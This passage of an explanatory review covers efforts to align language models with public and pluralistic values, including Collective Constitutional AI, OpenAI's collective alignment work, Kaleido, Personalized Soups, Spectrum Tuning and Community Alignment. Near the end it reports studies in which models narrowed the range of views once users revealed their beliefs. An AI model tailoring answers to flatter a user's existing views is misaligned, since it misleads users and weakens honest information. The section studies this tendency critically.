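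The sample was also entirely American, as the researchers acknowledge, and this affected the rules. Anthropic's constitution had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less wealthy cultures, but the public's had none, even though one of the example statements asked the AI to respect non-Western perspectives. A company that adopted the American public's rules could make its model worse for people outside the United States.

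Group-aware consensus partly answers the worry about majority rule. It protects a minority large and distinct enough for the algorithm to identify as an opinion group, but not a minority scattered across both groups. If a tenth of each group rejected a rule and everyone else accepted it, the rule would score 0.81 and pass. The researchers did not check how particular demographic groups had voted, partly to protect participants' privacy.

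The method also avoids the hardest disagreements. Under one proposed statement, the AI would put the common good before individual rights, and under another, it would put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither won enough support in both groups, so the constitution doesn't address the question, and the model has to handle it some other way. Huang and colleagues take the generally high agreement as a sign that public input could "transcend partisan divides". That seems optimistic, because many of the statements were general ones like "be kind", and people who agree on them may disagree about what they require in a real conversation. The researchers acknowledge this.

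Finally, nobody measured how faithfully the model followed its constitution. The evidence consists of the general tests and a set of example conversations, for which two of the researchers wrote prompts designed to bring out differences. Such prompts can show that the constitution had some effect, but not how often the model followed it. The researchers also trained both models on the same prompts, some of which had little to do with the public's principles, and the blog post calls this "likely a mistake".

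The researchers also doubted that they could have trained the models without close help from the people who invented Constitutional AI. One early version responded to "hey" by apologising for its previous "inappropriate and harmful" responses. Members of the public can write a constitution, but for now they need an AI company to train a model to follow it.

### What the companies did next

OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team after its grants, and by February 2025 it was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on a larger effort concerning the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries read a series of sensitive prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. They agreed with the Model Spec about 80 per cent of the time, and most of the disagreements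 involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

The 80 per cent figure is an indirect measure, because the participants never reviewed the Model Spec. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the document, then compared its rankings with the participants'. That model had already learned from data on human preferences, which may have made it agree with people more than the text alone would justify.

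Researchers and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI reviewed these internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. The company had reasons for keeping the decision to itself. For example, someone judging a single answer might not think about the risk of mass political manipulation. But this meant that the public was only consulted and could not require any change.

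The same participants had also rated and written criteria for good answers. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published these criteria that January in *CoVal*. The full collection has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and some contradict each other. On a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion told the model to leave out religious commentary unless asked, and another told it to include the Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, chosen mainly for their high ratings. The researchers acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

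The researchers tested the criteria on 982 people, some of whom had not taken part before. When two new answers had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one only a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores predicted the group's preferences better, matching its average ranking on about 75 per cent of comparisons.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists collective alignment among several sources of public feedback, but staff from across the company still approve the final text.

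Anthropic seems to have moved further from the idea of letting the public write the rules. In January 2026 it replaced Claude's constitution with a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but reported no public vote or survey in its announcement.

In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) criticises Anthropic for showing that public participation was feasible and then publishing a constitution that made no reference to the experiment. He argues that being open about its rules doesn't give the company democratic authority to set them. He also points out that a 50 per cent overlap with the public's constitution means a 50 per cent divergence.

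The argument about authority is strong, but the one about divergence is weaker. A principle that appears in only one document need not conflict with the other. For example, the public wanted responses to be creative, and nothing in Anthropic's 2023 list opposed that. The experiment would also be harder to repeat now. The 2023 constitution was a list of principles that people could vote on one at a time. The 2026 constitution mostly explains the reasons behind Claude's intended behaviour and how to weigh competing considerations, and a website for voting on single sentences is poorly suited to writing such a document.

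## Can one system serve people with conflicting values?

OpenAI's grants and Collective Constitutional AI were mostly aimed at finding rules people could agree on. Two other 2023 projects tried to preserve people's disagreements. ValuePrism and its model Kaleido lay out the competing values behind a decision, and Personalized Soups gives different users different models.

### Listing the values behind a decision

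Sorensen and colleagues wanted a model that could identify the considerations on each side of a choice. They began with 1.3 million situations that people had typed into the online demo of Delphi, an earlier AI system that made moral judgements, and kept 31,000. For each one, GPT-4 listed relevant values (things people cherish, such as honesty), rights (claims people have against others) and duties (what people owe to others). It also classified whether each value, right or duty supported the action, opposed it or could do either, and explained why. The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 entries, or about seven per situation.

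The researchers then trained Kaleido, a much smaller model, to generate such entries itself, rate their relevance, label whether they support or oppose the action, and explain the connection. For the relevance training, they used GPT-4's entries for a situation as relevant examples and entries from other situations as irrelevant ones. The full system generates 100 candidates, then drops the irrelevant and repetitive ones, leaving about eight.

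Kaleido can combine such considerations into an overall verdict on an action, such as lying to protect a friend's feelings:

verdict = sum over all considerations of [ relevance × support ]

The numbers below are invented and use a simplified scale from −1 (opposes) to +1 (supports), whereas Kaleido estimates separate probabilities for "supports", "opposes" and "either".

| Consideration | Relevance | Support | Contribution |
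|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.72 |
| Friend's well-being | 0.9 | +0.7 | +0.63 |
| Friend's right to the truth | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.30 |
| Total | | | −0.39 |

The total is negative, so the verdict is against lying. A user who doesn't want honesty to count can set its weight to zero, which removes the −0.72 and changes the total to +0.33, in favour of lying. The user can see what changed the verdict, which is hard to see with an ordinary chatbot. However, the friend's right to the truth overlaps with honesty and still counts against the lie, so a user who wanted to ignore the whole concern would have to find every entry that expresses it.

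The formula also treats relevance as importance. Kaleido's relevance score roughly estimates how likely GPT-4 was to mention a value in a given situation, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4 might mention politeness in almost every social situation, even if politeness doesn't matter much in any of them.

Many value pluralists would object to adding up the values. They think honesty and friendship have no common scale, so no number of points for one can make up for a loss of the other. Kaleido's total conflicts with this view, though its list of values does not. Sorensen and colleagues say they focus on modelling values rather than making judgements, and Kaleido's verdicts vary in accuracy. On one collection of moral judgements it was right 77.9 per cent of the time, compared with 51.6 per cent for always giving the most common answer. On another, the figures were 48.2 and 46.7 per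 cent.

Kaleido is more useful for detecting contested decisions. The researchers ran it on 1,367 moral scenarios that another team had already classed as clear or ambiguous. Kaleido's verdicts tended to be less certain on the ambiguous scenarios, although nobody had trained it to recognise them.

### How good is the list, and whose values are on it?

Three crowdworkers checked each entry in a tenth of ValuePrism, and all three approved 91 per cent of the entries. Crowdworkers who were asked to add anything missing made suggestions only 0.35 per cent of the time. GPT-4's lists may have been nearly complete, or people may find it hard to think of a missing value when a plausible list is already in front of them.

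Other crowdworkers compared Kaleido's lists with GPT-4's on 200 new situations. They preferred the largest version of Kaleido, which has 11 billion parameters, in 58.3 per cent of comparisons. Length probably explains part of this preference, since Kaleido's lists had 8.3 entries on average and GPT-4's had 7.0. When the researchers set a smaller version of Kaleido to produce about 11 entries, people preferred it to GPT-4 58 per cent of the time, but with five entries the figure fell to 39 per cent. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest version averaged 8.5 entries and people preferred it in only 32 per cent of comparisons.

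The relevance scores, which serve as weights in the formula, did worse. The researchers asked 18 people about each of 700 entries and compared the share who found an entry relevant with Kaleido's score. The correlation was only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on model size, and was lowest for the largest model.

GPT-4 generated every value in the dataset, so the researchers checked whether it had left out some people's views. They recruited 613 annotators, aiming to include groups that language models often treat unfairly, and asked them whether they agreed with the entries for 100 situations and whether any perspective was missing. They found no statistically significant differences between groups.

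This is weaker evidence than it sounds. A test can miss a real difference when a group is small, and only 34 of the annotators were Hispanic or Latino. All 613 lived in the United States, so we can't tell from the study whether people elsewhere would recognise their values in the list. Agreeing that a value is relevant is also easier than agreeing on how much weight it deserves, and most moral disagreements are probably about weight. A supporter and an opponent of assisted dying might both accept "autonomy" and "the sanctity of life" as relevant but weigh them differently.

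### One model for each preference

Jang and colleagues tried to give each user the kind of answer that user had asked for, rather than showing every user the same competing considerations. They used three pairs of opposed preferences.

| Subject | One preference | The opposite preference |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An elementary school student can easily understand it | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
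| Informativeness | Short and to the point | Very informative, with all the background |
| Style | Friendly, witty and humorous | Unfriendly |

A user picks one preference from each pair, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Jang and colleagues took one language model with 7 billion parameters and trained six versions of it, one for each preference. GPT-4 stood in for human raters and chose which of two answers fitted the preference better. When a user picks three preferences, the system averages the three matching models:

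merged model = w₁ × model 1 + w₂ × model 2 + w₃ × model 3, where w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

The averaging applies to the parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what a model does. If a parameter is 0.2 in the "short" model, 0.5 in the "friendly" model and 0.8 in the "expert" model, its value in the merged model is 0.5 when the three are weighted equally.

Surprisingly, averaging the parameters of separately trained models can produce a working model. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) had shown in June that this works if all the versions start from the same trained model, so that their parameters stay close together. In one experiment, the researchers trained one model to write complete news summaries and another to write factually accurate ones. By changing how much each model counted in the average, they got a range of compromises almost as good as those from training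 a separate model for each compromise. Jang and colleagues' contribution was to apply the method to preferences that directly oppose each other.

Merging saves little training when there are few pairs, but the saving grows quickly as pairs are added. With three pairs, Jang and colleagues needed six models to cover eight combinations. Each new pair adds two models and doubles the number of combinations. When the researchers added "sassy" and "sarcastic" to the styles, they had to train only two more models to cover all 16 combinations. Ten pairs would need 20 models for 1,024 combinations.

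They compared the merged models with five alternatives on 50 prompts. The strongest alternative was Prompted-MORL, a single model trained with reinforcement learning on all eight combinations of preferences, with the user's preferences written into the prompt. The table shows each method's average win rate against the others.

| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | 55.23% | 55.29% |
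| Prompted-MORL | 52.49% | 58.70% |
| Imitating answers that GPT-4 chose | 52.99% | 52.20% |
| Stating the preferences in the prompt, with no extra training | 51.68% | 44.74% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.57% | 46.71% |
| Original model | 44.04% | 42.36% |

GPT-4 ranked Personalized Soups first, but the 24 human judges preferred Prompted-MORL. The human result deserves more weight, because GPT-4 had also supplied the preferences the models learned from. Merging therefore seems to provide most of the benefit with less computation, but it doesn't seem to personalise better. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, since the researchers chose which saved version of each model to test using the same 50 prompts they tested it on.

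Personalisation had a cost as well. When the researchers asked GPT-4 simply which answer was better in general, ordinary RLHF won.

A bigger limitation is that all these preferences concern difficulty, length and tone. Someone who likes short answers has no reason to mind if a stranger gets long ones. Moral and political disagreements are often about what other people should do or be told, so giving each side its own model may satisfy neither. Jang and colleagues also never had to merge two opposed preferences, because each user chose only one from each pair. Their method doesn't help when people who disagree need a common answer.

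### Three things a pluralistic model could do

Kaleido and Personalized Soups have different goals, and in 2024 researchers gave those goals names. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguished three aims:

- Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
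- Steerable pluralism means faithfully adopting a particular viewpoint when asked.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population does.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether a city should have more car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic model would explain the case for expanding them, for expanding them with exemptions, and for keeping them as they are. A steerable model told to put people with limited mobility first would answer from that point of view. A distributional model would recommend expansion half the time if half the residents wanted it.

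If a model presents all reasonable answers, somebody must decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless choice gives weak positions the same standing as strong ones. If a model can adopt different viewpoints, somebody must decide which ones to allow, and a broad label such as a nationality can produce a stereotype, as it did in the GlobalOpinionQA tests. Matching a population's opinions requires choosing the population, and it reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

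Matching a population's overall views can also hide serious errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, with 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other favouring a policy. A model that swapped the groups' views would still match the population's overall support of 50 per cent exactly.

Kaleido comes closest to Overton pluralism, although it lists reasons instead of complete answers. Setting a value's weight to zero is a simple kind of steering. Personalized Soups is a clearer case, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it as steering. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as related but separate from pluralistic alignment, because a system can predict one user's wishes very well without representing the disagreements in a population. Neither of these 2023 projects tried to match the opinions of a population, which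 is what OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA measure.

### Are newer models any better at this?

Ordinary training seems to make models worse at two of the three aims. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained to follow instructions. On steering tasks, such as predicting a person's next survey answer from their earlier ones, the instruction-trained models were significantly less accurate than the base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only seven. They also matched the distribution of human opinions less closely on every dataset tested.

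Base models might have an unfair advantage in matching distributions, because spreading probability evenly can earn a good score. But spreading it evenly doesn't help predict a particular person's next answer, so the loss of steerability is harder to dismiss.

The researchers' remedy, Spectrum Tuning, trains a base model on many answers from the same source, such as one person's survey responses. The model has to predict each answer from a description and the answers before it. It does best if it starts by covering all the likely answers and narrows them down as it learns about the person. On GlobalOpinionQA, the gap between Gemma's answers and people's (0 is a perfect match) was 0.270 for the instruction-trained version, 0.094 for the base model and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning.

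Steering improved much less. After Spectrum Tuning, the models correctly predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey only 42 to 44 per cent of the time, compared with 41 to 42 per cent for the base models. The tuned models also generally did worse than instruction-trained models on standard tests of ability. The researchers suggest that the two goals may conflict so much that developers will need separate models.

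The evidence is less clear for Overton pluralism. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that training mostly combines several of a base model's answers into one longer reply and removes the unhelpful ones. If so, some of the diversity that seems lost in multiple-choice tests survives in ordinary conversation. But models still leave out a good deal. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the judgements of 1,208 Americans to measure how well eight models covered the different viewpoints on 60 questions. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 is full coverage.

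### People can't choose an answer they never see

All these methods depend on knowing what different people prefer. Developers usually learn this by having raters choose between a model's answers, but if the answers are all alike, the choices show very little about what the raters prefer.

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among answers the researchers had selected to express different values. For example, one person who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want religious comfort and another a secular reply. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 leading models answered the same prompts in English, they nearly always favoured secular values over traditional ones, and self-expression over security. The range of values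 in their answers covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

Neither sampling more answers from the same model nor using all 21 models helped much, but asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15 to 60 per cent. The researchers then tried to train models towards particular values. Models trained with the usual answers beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance, while those trained with the more varied answers won roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. Because GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, the experiment shows that models can learn such preferences from varied answers, but not that real users would be happier.

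Jang and colleagues had avoided the problem on a small scale by telling the model which preference to aim for when it wrote the answers. Zhang and colleagues used their own method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagreed.

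### Does personalisation just tell people what they want to hear?

The main objection to personalisation is that it may reinforce what users already believe. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* offers some indirect evidence. It compares models' open-ended answers with the range of claims people make in real discussions, and reports that the models covered fewer views once a user had revealed a belief. Törnberg and Schimmel found a similar shift in models' survey answers when users stated their politics. Nobody had deliberately personalised these models, so a system built to please each user might narrow its answers even more. Neither study followed users to see whether their opinions became stronger.

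One reply is to personalise only within limits. In the *Roadmap*, Sorensen and colleagues support letting users adapt a model to many viewpoints inside an acceptable range, which could exclude hate speech, for example. This deals with extreme requests but doesn't really answer the objection, because a model could stay within that range and still give a conservative only conservative arguments, all of them reasonable.

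A better answer may be to limit which parts of a reply users can change. Most of Jang and colleagues' preferences could apply to an explanation of gun control without removing either side's arguments. A model could be brief and friendly for one user and detailed and formal for another, while still telling both where people disagree. This would not satisfy users who want the model to share their values, sometimes with good reason. If Zhang and colleagues are right about the models' defaults, a grieving person who would find comfort in their faith will usually get a secular reply unless they ask otherwise.
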